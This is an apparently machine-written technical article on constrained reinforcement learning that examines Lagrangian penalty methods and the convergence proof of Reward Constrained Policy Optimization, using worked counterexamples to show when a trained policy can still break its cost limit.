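# Reward penalties in constrained reinforcement learning: when does a local optimum satisfy the original constraint?

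## Constrained reinforcement learning, penalties and multipliers

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, a cost, and the agent must collect as much reward as possible while keeping the cost under a limit. A walking robot might earn reward for the distance it covers and incur cost for the strain on its motors. In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning* that researchers adopt this as the standard way to pose safe exploration problems, in which an agent must avoid doing damage while it learns.

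The usual method multiplies the constrained quantity by a weight, subtracts the result from the reward, and raises the weight for as long as the agent keeps breaking the limit. This adds a few lines of code to almost any reinforcement learning algorithm. It is harder to say whether training will end with the limit satisfied. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) gives the best-known proof that it does, but the proof relies on an assumption about the points where training can get stuck.

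### Policies, returns and gradients

At each step the agent observes a state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities it does not know in advance. The agent's policy, written π, gives the probability of choosing each available action in every state. The policy is now usually a neural network with adjustable parameters θ.

The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

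r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. J_R denotes the expected return, which is the average return over all the runs a policy could produce.

Policy gradient methods improve J_R by changing θ a little at a time. They estimate the direction of steepest improvement from sampled runs:

∇J = E[ Σₜ (G − b) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here G is the return of the run and b is a baseline, such as the average return of recent runs. The update makes a run's actions more probable if its return was above the baseline and less probable if it was below. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) shows that under mild smoothness conditions the formula holds for any bounded function of a run, so it can give the gradient of a cost as well as a reward. An algorithm can add up the sampled rewards to get G, or it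 can train a second network, the critic, to predict the return. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes both options. A critic makes the estimates less noisy but can bias them.

All of these methods compare a policy only with its near neighbours, so a much better policy far away in θ does not affect the update.

### The constrained problem and the forms a limit can take

The set-up so far is a Markov decision process. Give each step a cost c as well, write J_C for the expected cost of a run under the policy and α for the most it may be, and the result is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP:

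maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ α

A policy with J_C ≤ α is feasible. One with J_C > α is inadmissible, however much reward it earns.

That line does not specify how to compute the cost of a run. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, catalogue seven ways to do so. Five forms matter most here. As an example, a robot runs for 1,000 steps, with γ = 0.99. From step 100, it scrapes along an obstacle for ten steps, at a cost of 1 per step.

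| Form of the limit | What the limit applies to | Value for this run |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … | about 3.5 |
| Episode total | c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … | 10 |
| Average per step | episode total ÷ number of steps | 0.01 |
| Probability of failure | share of runs with any contact | counts as one failure |
| Limit in every state | each step's cost separately | ten breaches of a limit of 0 |

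Theoretical work often uses the discounted sum because it has the same structure as the return, so the two can be combined into one quantity. Practical limits tend to take other forms. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach the charging station before its total energy use exceeds the battery's capacity. This total is undiscounted, since a unit of energy drains the battery by the same amount whenever it is used. Tessler and colleagues limited the average torque of simulated robots in one set of experiments and the crash probability of a simulated Mars rover in another.

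A limit on the probability of failure also fits this form. If a run has a cost of 1 when it fails and 0 when it does not, the expected cost is the probability of failure. In principle, a limit that applies in every state fits too, with a cost of 1 for any run that ever breaks the per-step limit and α set to zero.

Even so, the forms are not interchangeable. The probability of ever entering an unsafe state can never exceed the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states, so a limit on the expected count enforces the same limit on the probability, but not the reverse. Suppose a robot gets stuck against a wall in one run out of a hundred and stays there for 500 steps. Its failure probability is 0.01 and its expected number of unsafe steps is 5, so its policy satisfies a cap of 0.05 on the probability but violates the same cap on the expected count. Mestres and colleagues also note that a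 suitable cumulative cost can imply the probabilistic limit without being equivalent to it.

Expected cost is also an average over runs, so a policy that costs 0 in half its runs and 50 in the other half satisfies a limit of 25. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the standard constraint gives no guarantee about any single run, and that measuring the expectation exactly would take infinitely many runs. Researchers have also used limits that must hold with certainty, with planetary exploration and medical treatment in mind. Wachi and colleagues note that these limits usually lead to a lower reward.

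### The Lagrangian and the dual update

The standard way to train under a limit goes back to Lagrange multipliers in calculus. It folds the objective and the constraint into one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − α), with λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ is the amount of reward that one unit of cost cancels. For a given λ, the term λα is constant and does not affect which policy is best. So when the limit applies to a sum of costs discounted in the same way as the reward, training on L is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning on the penalised reward r − λc.

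The policy is chosen to maximize L and the multiplier λ to minimize it, and the order matters. Some formulations, such as the one in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), fix the policy and then minimize over λ. If the policy violates the constraint, λ can grow without bound and drive L to minus infinity, so no infeasible policy can be optimal. If the policy is feasible, the minimum over λ makes the penalty term zero, which leaves J_R. This version is therefore equivalent to the original problem. Tessler and colleagues, as well as Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead fix λ and maximize over the policy, then minimize the result over λ. This is the dual problem, whose optimal value is never below that of the original, though the two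 need not be equal.

Training code follows the second order approximately. It updates the policy often and the multiplier slowly, by the dual update:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − α))

The step size η is a small positive number. λ rises when the measured cost is above the limit and falls when it is below, but never goes below zero. The sample code in *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for SafePO, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, uses a limit of 25, a starting λ of 0.001 and a step size of 0.035. If an episode has a cost of 50, the plain rule adds 0.035 × (50 − 25) to λ, raising it to 0.876. One unit of cost then counts nearly as much as one unit of reward. If the cost then falls to 20, λ drops to 0.701.

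Apart from the floor at zero, λ is η times the running total of past violations. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) points out that control engineers call this integral control, which tends to overshoot.

A critic's prediction of the cost is a convenient value for J_C in the λ update, but it can be biased. In the experiments of *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022), this bias prevented the agent from learning a safe policy at all. Updating λ from the real, undiscounted cost of each training episode fixed this. OmniSafe also uses measured episode costs, according to the library's *Lagrangian Methods*.

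### A fixed multiplier or a learned one

The older approach is to choose λ by hand and keep it fixed, which Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) observe in *Position* is the dual update with η = 0. They object that the person running the training has a limit in mind but must express it as an exchange rate between reward and cost. The penalised reward does not contain α, and the only way to find out what cost a given λ produces is to train a model and measure it. In one of their examples, a network had to lose at least half its parameters, and a bisection search over the penalty took seven complete training runs to reach the target.

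A value of λ that suits one task may also suit another poorly. Tessler and colleagues trained six simulated robots with a torque limit of 25%. With λ = 0.1, the Swimmer robot exceeded the limit, using 32.8%. The same λ brought HalfCheetah down to 13.9%, far below the limit, and its reward fell from about 2,990 without a penalty to slightly below zero. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight values from 0.3 to 1,000 and kept the largest one up to which the average return stayed above 75% of its unpenalised level. That value was 1 in a simple navigation task called DarkRoom and 30 in two other tasks. Spoor and colleagues tested 25 values between 0.1 and 10 on eight standard tasks and also found that the best choice depends heavily on the task. For this reason, *SafeDojo* (2026), a method for training robot-control models, replaced a fixed penalty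 with an adaptive multiplier.

Training with a fixed λ may not solve the constrained problem, even if λ is the optimal multiplier λ*. Spoor and colleagues repeat the common claim that the two are equivalent, but Szepesvári (2020), in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, calls this argument seriously flawed and gives a counterexample that is hard to dispute. Fixing λ leaves an ordinary Markov decision process, which always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning that it never randomises, but some constrained problems have no deterministic solution.

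Szepesvári's example has two states, left and right, and a horizon of one step. The agent starts on the left with probability 3/4. Moving right from there earns +1 on the main reward and −1 on a second reward, whose average must not fall below zero. Staying left earns zero on both, and starting on the right earns +1 on both. The best feasible policy stays left with probability 2/3 and earns an average main reward of 0.5. The best feasible deterministic policy always stays left and earns 0.25. At λ*, the best feasible policy is still optimal for the penalised problem, but so are infinitely many others, and the penalised reward does not distinguish between them.

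The situation can be worse with general non-convex functions. Ramirez and colleagues minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below a level ε. Every penalty weight below 1 gives π/2, which breaks the limit, and every weight above 1 gives 0, which satisfies the limit but makes x smaller than necessary. No weight gives the correct answer, arcsin ε.

A learned multiplier at least responds to α. On a small classification task that required an average predicted probability of 70%, Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 penalty weights and none came within a percentage point of the target, though they concede that a finer search might have found one that worked. Of the same 20 numbers, 15 worked as step sizes for the dual update. This was one easy supervised problem, and tuning is harder in reinforcement learning. OmniSafe warns users that the method is sensitive to the initial λ and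 the learning rate. High values reduce the reward, and low values may let the agent break the limit. Learning λ means the user no longer has to guess the penalty weight, but still has to make an easier guess about how fast to adjust it.

### Where training can come to rest

If a policy has a single parameter θ, its cost J_C can be plotted as a curve over θ, and the limit, say 1, as a horizontal line. The feasible set is every θ at which the curve lies on or below the line, and it may consist of several separate intervals.

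Now suppose the curve has two valleys, with floors at costs of 0.5 and 2. Both floors are local minima, because a small step either way raises the cost, but only the first is feasible. A procedure that starts on the slopes of the second valley and only moves downhill will stop at an infeasible local minimum, where the cost is 2, twice the limit.

The curve is level at the bottom of each valley and at the top of the ridge between them. All three are stationary points, where the gradient gives no direction of improvement. With a second parameter, the curve becomes a surface, which can also have stationary points called saddle points. A saddle point is like a mountain pass, which is the lowest point along the ridge and the highest point on the path that crosses it.

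In the literature, "saddle point" can also mean a saddle point of the Lagrangian, which is a pair of a policy and a multiplier at which changing the policy alone cannot raise L and changing the multiplier alone cannot lower it. Constrained training aims for this kind, while descent on the cost should avoid the mountain-pass kind. Tessler and colleagues use both senses in their appendices.

Raising λ may not move a policy out of a local minimum of the cost where the constraint is still violated. A larger multiplier gives the cost more weight, but every small change to the policy from that point increases the cost. Ramirez and colleagues remark that a multiplier that never stops growing often means that no solution can satisfy the constraint. The multiplier would also keep growing if a feasible policy existed but training had settled on an infeasible one.

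Such claims can be checked by hand on a much smaller problem, in which the agent makes one choice and the episode ends. Arm A gives reward 1 and cost 1, arm B gives reward 0 and cost 0, and the limit on the expected cost is 0.3. A policy is a single number p, the probability of picking A, and both J_R and J_C equal p. The feasible policies are those with p from 0 to 0.3, and the best is p = 0.3.

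If training settles at a point where no small change to the parameters improves the objective, does the resulting policy meet the limit? The same question applies to this one-parameter policy and to a network with millions of parameters.

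## The convergence proof for Reward Constrained Policy Optimization

Tessler and colleagues claim that a local optimum satisfies the original constraint as long as the cost has no local minimum above the limit. Their algorithm, Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), uses the Lagrangian method with one change, which is that it trains the policy on one version of the cost and updates λ using another. The assumption about local minima matters only when λ never stops growing, and in that case it is slightly too weak.

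### Three updates at three speeds

RCPO adjusts a critic, a policy and a multiplier. The critic changes fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest of all.

The algorithm needs two costs because training moves the critic's prediction for one state towards the cost of the current step plus γ times its prediction for the next state. The predicted quantity must therefore split up in this way, which an average over a whole run generally does not. RCPO instead trains the critic and the policy on the guiding cost J_Cγ, the discounted sum of the per-step costs, which does split up this way and is used whatever form the original limit takes. It still updates λ from J_C, the quantity the limit applies to, measured on sampled runs.

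Suppose a robot has a limit of 0.25 on its average torque, and λ is currently 0.5. One pass of training goes like this:

1. The robot acts, earns a reward of 2 and incurs a cost of 0.4. The penalised reward is 2 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.8.
2. The critic's prediction was 10 for the old state and is 9 for the new one. With γ = 0.99, a better estimate for the old state is 1.8 + 0.99 × 9 = 10.71, so the critic's prediction moves up a little.
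3. The action turned out 0.71 better than predicted, so the policy update makes it more probable.
4. At the end of the run the average torque is 0.30, and λ rises by η₁ × (0.30 − 0.25).

The step sizes η₁ for λ and η₂ for the policy must shrink over time and meet three conditions. Each must have an infinite sum, so that the updates can move λ and the policy any distance. Their squares must have a finite sum, so that the sampling noise averages out. The ratio η₁/η₂ must go to zero, so that the policy has time to settle before λ changes noticeably. For example, η₁ = 1/k and η₂ = 1/k^0.8 at update k meet all three conditions. The ratio can shrink slowly, though. In this example, it is still about 1/16 after a million updates.

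In the experiments, Tessler and colleagues used a much smaller learning rate for λ than for the policy, as the theory requires. But they set the critic's learning rate to half the policy's, although the theory requires the critic to learn faster. Learning rates are only a rough guide to how fast a neural network changes, so this may have done no harm. Still, the mismatch means the proof describes an idealised version of the algorithm they ran.

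### Assumptions 2 and 4

The paper has three formal results. "Almost surely" means with probability 1, and a fixed point is a policy and multiplier pair that further updates would leave unchanged on average.

| Result | Main conditions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 | Step sizes as above, bounded noise, parameters that do not run off to infinity | The policy and λ converge almost surely to a fixed point |
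| Lemma 1 | Bounded returns (Assumption 1), and every local minimum of J_C is feasible (Assumption 2) | The fixed point satisfies J_C ≤ α |
| Theorem 2 | Every local minimum of J_Cγ satisfies J_C ≤ α (Assumption 4) | RCPO, with its critic and guiding cost, converges almost surely to a feasible fixed point |

Theorem 2 covers the algorithm that people use. Assumption 4 requires that the original constraint hold at every point where descent on the guiding cost can converge.

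Tessler and colleagues defend this link with the example of a robot whose average torque is limited. A policy that applies zero torque at every step is feasible and is a local minimum of both J_C and J_Cγ. They argue that the guarantee holds if gradient descent can reach such a policy from any θ.

The first half of this argument shows that some local minimum satisfies the constraint, but others may violate it. The proof therefore needs descent to reach a satisfying minimum from any starting point, which is close to what the theorem was supposed to establish. Torque is also an easy case, because the robot can reduce it by doing less. If the constraint limited falls instead, a robot with slack motors would violate it about as badly as possible.

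According to the paper's appendix, without Assumption 2 the algorithm is guaranteed only to reach a stationary point, which may violate the constraint. The constraint then acts as a regulariser, a term that discourages costly behaviour without enforcing any particular level, and the largest allowed λ sets its maximum strength. Without Assumption 4, the gradient of the guiding cost may be a poor approximation of the original gradient. Tessler and colleagues suggest estimating the original gradient from complete runs instead. This method doesn't use the critic, so it needs more data and produces noisier updates.

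Papers that cite the result can omit these warnings. Spooner and Savani (2020), in *A Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm with Downside Risk Constraints*, describe RCPO as having "provable convergence guarantees under standard assumptions" and then train it with a different guiding cost, an upper bound on the expected shortfall of the return below a target. The step-size conditions are standard, but Assumptions 2 and 4 are claims about the shape of a particular cost function, so anyone who uses a new cost or policy network has to justify them again.

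### What the dual update guarantees by itself

Suppose the cost limit is 0.25 and training settles on a policy with a cost of 0.35. Every dual update then adds 0.1 × η₁ to λ. The step sizes sum to infinity, so λ grows without bound unless it is capped. If λ settles without being held at a cap, the cost must therefore be at or below the limit.

This argument does not mention local minima. It also works whatever cost trained the policy, because λ responds to the original J_C. In practice most code gives λ a maximum value, λ_max, and the place where λ comes to rest then determines what one can conclude:

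| Resting place of λ | Cost of the policy |
|---|---|
| 0 | J_C ≤ α |
| Between 0 and λ_max | J_C = α |
| λ_max | J_C ≥ α |

Tessler and colleagues modelled their proof on *Variance-Constrained Actor-Critic Algorithms for Discounted and Average Reward MDPs* (Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh, 2014), which limits the variance of the return. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh prove, without any assumption about local minima, that the final policy satisfies their limit when λ ends in [0, λ_max). Their preceding theorem also allows λ to end at λ_max, but they don't address that case when they conclude that the final policy is feasible.

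Even in a very simple problem, the policy can violate the constraint when Assumption 2 holds if the cap on λ is too low. In the two-armed problem from the previous section, the limit is 0.3 and the cost equals p, the probability of choosing arm A. The only local minimum of the cost is p = 0, so Assumption 2 holds. If λ is capped at 0.5, arm A is still worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 after the penalty and arm B is worth 0, so the policy always picks A. The cost then stays at 1 and λ stays at its cap.

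*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) handles this by doubling λ_max whenever λ converges to it and then resuming training. The algorithm returns a policy only once λ has settled below the current cap. This stopping rule is sensible, and in the two-armed problem one or two doublings would make arm A unattractive. But if training has settled on a policy that no penalty can change, the doubling never ends. The paper also assumes that some policy lies strictly below the limit, but this alone doesn't guarantee that training can find it.

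Tessler and colleagues remove the cap on λ, noting in a footnote that λ_max can be infinite when Assumption 2 holds. The algorithm can then violate the constraint in the long run only if λ grows forever, so Assumption 2 has to cover that case.

For a fixed λ, and away from the edges of the parameter range, the policy settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull of the penalty:

∇J_R = λ∇J_C, or equivalently ∇J_C = ∇J_R / λ

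If the reward gradient is bounded, the right-hand side shrinks to zero as λ grows, so the policy moves towards stationary points of the cost. If those points are local minima, their cost is below the limit by Assumption 2, which completes the proof. With a guiding cost, the same reasoning applies to J_Cγ and Assumption 4.

### An infeasible point that is not a local minimum

But stationary points need not be local minima. An invented example, which comes from none of these papers, shows what can go wrong. Let the policy have one parameter θ between −1 and 1, with

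J_R = θ, J_C = (θ³ + 1)/2, α = 0.1

The cost rises from 0 at θ = −1 to 1 at θ = 1 and never falls in between, so its only local minimum is θ = −1. The feasible policies are those with θ below about −0.93, so this minimum is feasible and Assumption 2 holds.

The slope of the Lagrangian in θ is 1 − (3/2)λθ². While λ is below 2/3, this is positive everywhere and training pushes θ up to 1. Once λ passes 2/3, gradient ascent from any positive θ settles at

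θ = √(2/(3λ))

This is positive for every λ, so the cost never gets down to 0.5, let alone 0.1.

| λ | θ after training | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.816 | 0.772 |
| 10 | 0.258 | 0.509 |
| 100 | 0.082 | 0.5003 |
| 1,000 | 0.026 | 0.50001 |

The violation stays above 0.4, so λ keeps rising, and θ moves slowly towards zero without crossing it. A favourable starting point does not prevent this if λ rises slowly enough. RCPO's published pseudocode starts with λ = 0, so the reward then moves θ up to 1 from anywhere in the range before the penalty has any effect.

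This example corresponds to a decision problem with a single step and four arms, one for each combination of reward (1 or −1) and cost (1 or 0). The policy picks a reward of 1 with probability (1 + θ)/2 and, independently, a cost of 1 with probability (1 + θ³)/2. Since there is only one step, the guiding cost and the original cost are the same, and the example also satisfies Assumption 4. The unusual parameterisation creates the trap, because an agent that could set the four probabilities separately would choose the arm with reward 1 and cost 0.

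The example uses exact gradients, which the bounded-noise condition permits. With noisy gradients, θ might escape. At λ = 100, it only has to jump from 0.082 to below −0.082, and gradient ascent then moves it to −1, where the cost is 0. But λ then falls, and once it drops below 2/3, gradient ascent moves θ back up to 1.

Theorem 1 requires stable parameters, so it can fairly be read as excluding this counterexample to Lemma 1, in which λ goes to infinity. But if λ is sure to converge to a finite value without being stopped by a cap, the dual update already guarantees feasibility and Assumption 2 is unnecessary. If λ is not sure to do so, Assumption 2 is needed but does not guarantee feasibility.

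### The missing condition on saddle points

The proof of Lemma 1 gets from stationary points to local minima by citing *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2017). The theorem there is that gradient descent from a random start almost surely avoids strict saddles, which are stationary points where the surface curves downwards in at least one direction (the Hessian matrix of second derivatives has a negative eigenvalue). Local maxima with such a direction also count as strict saddles. Tessler and colleagues take from the theorem the stronger claim that gradient descent almost surely converges to a local minimum.

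An example in that paper shows why the curvature matters. The function ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y² has a saddle at the origin and local minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Near the origin, each gradient descent step of size 0.1 multiplies x by 0.9 and y by about 1.1. Even if y starts at a millionth, it grows to 0.1 in about 120 steps, so the algorithm moves away from the saddle. It converges to the origin only if y starts at exactly zero, which has probability zero for a random start.

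The cubic cost has no such escape because its slope and second derivative are both zero at θ = 0, which makes the point degenerate. Plain gradient descent with small steps converges to zero from every positive θ, which is half of all possible starts.

Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016) give an earlier version of the result in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*. They explicitly require every stationary point to be either a local minimum or a strict saddle. They call this condition necessary in the worst case, because deciding whether a highly degenerate point is a local minimum can be computationally intractable.

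Lemma 1 can be repaired by adding the assumption that every infeasible stationary point of the cost is a strict saddle. If the policy settles at a local maximum of the penalised objective in the interior of the parameter range, J_R − λJ_C cannot curve upwards there in any direction, so the curvature of J_C in each direction is at least that of J_R divided by λ. This lower bound goes to zero as λ grows, so such policies cannot end up at a point where the cost curves strictly downwards in some direction, as it does at a strict saddle.

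It is less clear how much this matters in practice, because a small change to the cost removes a degenerate point. Adding 0.01θ to the cubic cost gives the flat spot a slope of 0.01, so θ escapes once λ passes 100. If 0.01θ is subtracted instead, a true local minimum appears near θ = 0.08, far above the limit, which Assumption 2 would have excluded. I expect few real costs to fall exactly between these two cases. A nearly flat cost can still cause trouble, because λ has to become very large before the policy moves.

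The saddle theorem also applies to a simpler algorithm than RCPO. It assumes exact gradients of one fixed function and a constant step size below a bound that shrinks as the function gets more sharply curved. For the cubic example, the bound is 1/(3λ), or about 0.033 at λ = 10 and 0.0033 at λ = 100, so no constant step size satisfies it for every λ. In RCPO, the gradients are noisy, the step sizes shrink and the function changes whenever λ does.

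Later work closes part of this gap. *First-order methods almost always avoid saddle points* (2019) extends the result to step sizes that shrink to zero. *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too* (2025) extends it to an algorithm that chooses its step size as it runs. However, the 2025 paper also gives a function on which an initial step size of 1 sends every starting point more than 2 units from the origin straight to a strict saddle, and its result still covers only strict saddles.

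Projection is a more awkward problem. If an update takes θ outside a fixed box, RCPO moves it back inside, and *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* calls such projections necessary for convergence. Yet *Convergence to Second-Order Stationarity for Constrained Non-Convex Optimization* (Nouiehed, Lee and Razaviyayn, 2018) shows that projection can make gradient descent converge to a strict saddle with positive probability, even with a single straight boundary. In its example, iterates from a whole region of starting points reach the boundary and then move along it to the saddle. The downhill direction out of the saddle leads away from the boundary, but the gradient keeps pushing the iterates against it. A box large enough that θ never reaches its sides during training would avoid this.

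### What else the proof takes for granted

The argument about separate speeds needs the policy's resting point to vary continuously with λ. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* restates the underlying theorem, which requires the resting point of the fast variable to be a Lipschitz function of the slow one, so it cannot jump. The two-armed problem does not meet this condition, because the best p drops from 1 to 0 as λ passes 1. The appendix to the RCPO paper does not check the condition. Its last step writes λ as a function of the final policy, as though λ were the fast variable, and refers readers to a textbook for the full proof.

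Removing the cap on λ also causes a problem here. The proof of Theorem 1 gives λ_max a finite value, but Lemma 1 then sets it to infinity and keeps the theorem's conclusion that the process converges. A more recent proof in *CLAUSE* (2025), a system for reasoning over knowledge graphs, has a similar weakness. It is meant to show convergence to a stationary point that meets the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum, which include satisfying the limit. One of its assumptions is that the penalised objective is smooth for any fixed multiplier. The objective can become steeper and more sharply curved as the multiplier grows, so this assumption does not cover the case where λ increases without bound.

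The critic has to be accurate as well. Tessler and colleagues argue that it converges because the update rule is a contraction, meaning that each application brings any two sets of predictions closer together. This is true when the critic stores a separate value for every state, but it does not automatically carry over to a neural network. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh prove convergence for a linear critic, which predicts values as a weighted sum of fixed features. But this critic converges to an approximation, and their feasibility result applies to the variance it estimates, which may differ from the true variance. In RCPO, a biased critic can still lead to the wrong policy, but its bias does not keep violations from registering in the dual update, which uses measured costs.

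Restricting the class of policies can give a firmer guarantee. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) proves that the last iterate converges for log-linear policies, in which the logarithm of each action's probability is a weighted sum of features, up to a normalising constant. These policies are much simpler than the neural networks that RCPO trains. The paper also criticises an earlier method because it projects the policy in an impractical way and must re-estimate the critic after every policy update.

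RCPO's theorems describe what happens after unlimited training. They give no convergence rate, so they don't bound how far the cost may exceed the limit after a given number of steps. Tessler and colleagues stopped training each simulated robot after a million samples.

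## Theory: when the cost has local minima that break the limit

Assumption 2 in RCPO's proof excludes infeasible local minima, and the repaired version of Lemma 1 also excludes flat infeasible points. If the policy has a separate parameter for every state and action, and training starts in every state, both conditions hold whenever a feasible policy exists. If either property is missing, Assumption 2 can fail even in a problem with two actions and two steps. It can also fail with both properties present if the limits must hold in the worst of several environments.

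### One parameter for every state and action

Suppose the policy is a table that lists the probability of each action in each state, and the limit applies to a discounted sum of costs. The expected cost is not a convex function of the table's entries, so it could in principle have local minima that are not global. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves that it has none if training has a positive probability of starting in each state. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) reaches the same conclusion with a different proof.

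The first proof uses the performance difference lemma, which compares the costs of two policies π and π′:

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σₛ d′(s) Σₐ π′(a | s) A(s, a)

Here d′(s) is the fraction of time the agent spends in state s under π′, with later steps discounted. A(s, a) is the advantage of action a under π. For costs, this is the expected extra cost of taking a once in state s and then following π, compared with following π from the start. If the advantage is negative, taking a has a lower expected cost than following π in that state.

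Now let π′ be the cheapest policy and suppose that π costs more. The left-hand side is negative, so at least one term on the right must be negative too. In other words, π′ visits some state s in which some action a has a negative advantage. If π shifts a small amount of probability δ onto a in that state, its cost changes by about

δ × d(s) × A(s, a) / (1 − γ)

where d(s) is the share of time that π itself spends in s. The change is a decrease as long as d(s) is above zero. A policy that can reduce its cost this way is not a stationary point, so only the cheapest policies can be stationary.

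Coverage keeps d(s) above zero because, if runs start in s with probability μ(s), every policy spends at least a share (1 − γ)μ(s) of its discounted time there.

Agarwal and colleagues turn this argument into an inequality known as gradient domination:

J_C(π) − lowest possible cost ≤ D/(1 − γ) × G(π)

G(π) is the largest decrease in cost that the gradient predicts for a move from π to any other policy. D is the largest ratio, over all states, of the share of time the lowest-cost policy spends in a state to the probability that training starts there. At a stationary point G is zero, so the cost is the lowest possible. If any feasible policy exists, that lowest cost is at or below α, so every stationary point is feasible. Assumption 2 then requires only that the problem has a solution.

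This also removes the difficulty with saddle points, because the cost has no infeasible saddles or flat spots. The edges of the parameter range are not a problem either, because G covers only moves to valid policies. The penalised reward r − λc is an ordinary reward, so gradient ascent with a fixed λ finds a globally best policy for that λ.

Training may start from a different distribution of states than the one the limit refers to. This doesn't matter when the only goal is to minimise the cost. A classic theorem of Bellman and Dreyfus shows that a single policy has the lowest cost from every starting state, so a policy that minimises the cost over all the training starts also minimises it from the limit's distribution. But the best policy under a constraint can depend on where runs start.

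Guaranteed convergence can be very slow. With 100 states, four actions and γ = 0.99, the bound of Agarwal and colleagues allows more than 10¹⁶ updates before plain gradient steps find a policy within 1 of the best value, on a scale from 0 to 100. This is a worst case, and real training may need far fewer. The natural policy gradient rescales each update to cancel the effect of how often the agent visits each state. Their bound for it is 20,000 updates for the same accuracy, whatever the number of states. Both figures assume exact gradients. When gradients must be estimated, an agent that almost never visits a state will struggle to estimate the advantages that the natural gradient needs there.

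Most code uses a softmax policy, which computes each probability from unrestricted parameters, instead of a table of probabilities. With full coverage and small enough steps, gradient ascent still converges to the best policy, but Agarwal and colleagues prove no rate and conjecture that convergence can take exponentially long in the number of states. Softmax multiplies the gradient for each action by that action's probability. If the reward has already pushed the probability of a safe action down to 0.0001, the gradient that would raise it again is 10,000 times smaller than with a table. This can easily happen when λ starts at zero, as in RCPO's pseudocode. A log barrier, a term that strongly penalises probabilities near zero, restores a polynomial rate but adds a small bias.

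### An agent that does not know which step it is on

With fewer parameters than states, Assumption 2 can fail even if a feasible policy exists. Suppose an agent acts twice, choosing a or b each time, and cannot tell the first step from the second. Its policy is then a single number p, the probability of choosing a. The cost depends on the pair of actions:

| Actions | Probability | Cost | Reward |
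|---|---|---|---|
| a, then a | p² | 0.4 | 1 |
| One of each | 2p(1 − p) | 1 | 0 |
| b, then b | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0 |

The expected reward is p² and the expected cost is

J_C = 0.4p² + 2p(1 − p) = 2p − 1.6p²

With a limit of α = 0.1, the feasible policies are those with p up to about 0.052. The cost rises from 0 at p = 0 to a peak of 0.625 at p = 0.625, then falls to 0.4 at p = 1, so "always a" is an infeasible local minimum. If an agent at this minimum starts to choose b occasionally, nearly all the pairs that change become mixed pairs, which have the highest cost. The agent would have to move most of the way to "always b" before the cost fell below 0.4.

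The slope of the penalised objective p² − λ(2p − 1.6p²) is

2(1 + 1.6λ)p − 2λ

This is positive whenever p is above λ/(1 + 1.6λ), a threshold that rises with λ but never reaches 0.625.

| λ | Training pushes p up to 1 from any p above | Slope at p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.385 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 0.588 | 14 |
| 100 | 0.621 | 122 |

So every value of λ drives p to 1 from any starting point above 0.625. The cost stays at 0.4, which is 0.3 over the limit, and each dual update adds 0.3η to λ for as long as training runs. A larger λ strengthens the trap, because in this region the penalty itself pushes the agent towards a.

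As in the previous section's cubic example, a better starting point does not help if λ starts at zero. Starting from p = 0.5, λ would have to start above 2.5 to move the policy towards "always b". Even then, the policy may not stay there, because λ falls once the limit is satisfied. If exploration keeps p at 0.01, p starts to rise again once λ drops below about 0.01, and a slowly changing λ cannot stop it before it reaches 1.

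Knowing which step it is on would not help this agent escape the local minimum. With separate probabilities p₁ and p₂ for the two steps, the cost is p₁ + p₂ − 1.6p₁p₂, so at p₁ = p₂ = 1, lowering either probability by 0.01 adds 0.006 to the cost. To escape, the agent would need to base its second choice on its first, which it still cannot observe.

Bhandari and Russo give a similar example with an endless run. An agent moves between a left and a right state. Staying on the left costs 1 per step, staying on the right costs nothing and switching sides costs 2. The agent chooses to go right with the same probability θ in both states. For γ above 1/2, the best policy is θ = 1, and it belongs to the class. If runs start on either side with equal probability and γ = 0.9, the discounted cost, multiplied by 1 − γ to turn it into an average per step, works out as

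1.05 + 1.75θ − 2.7θ²

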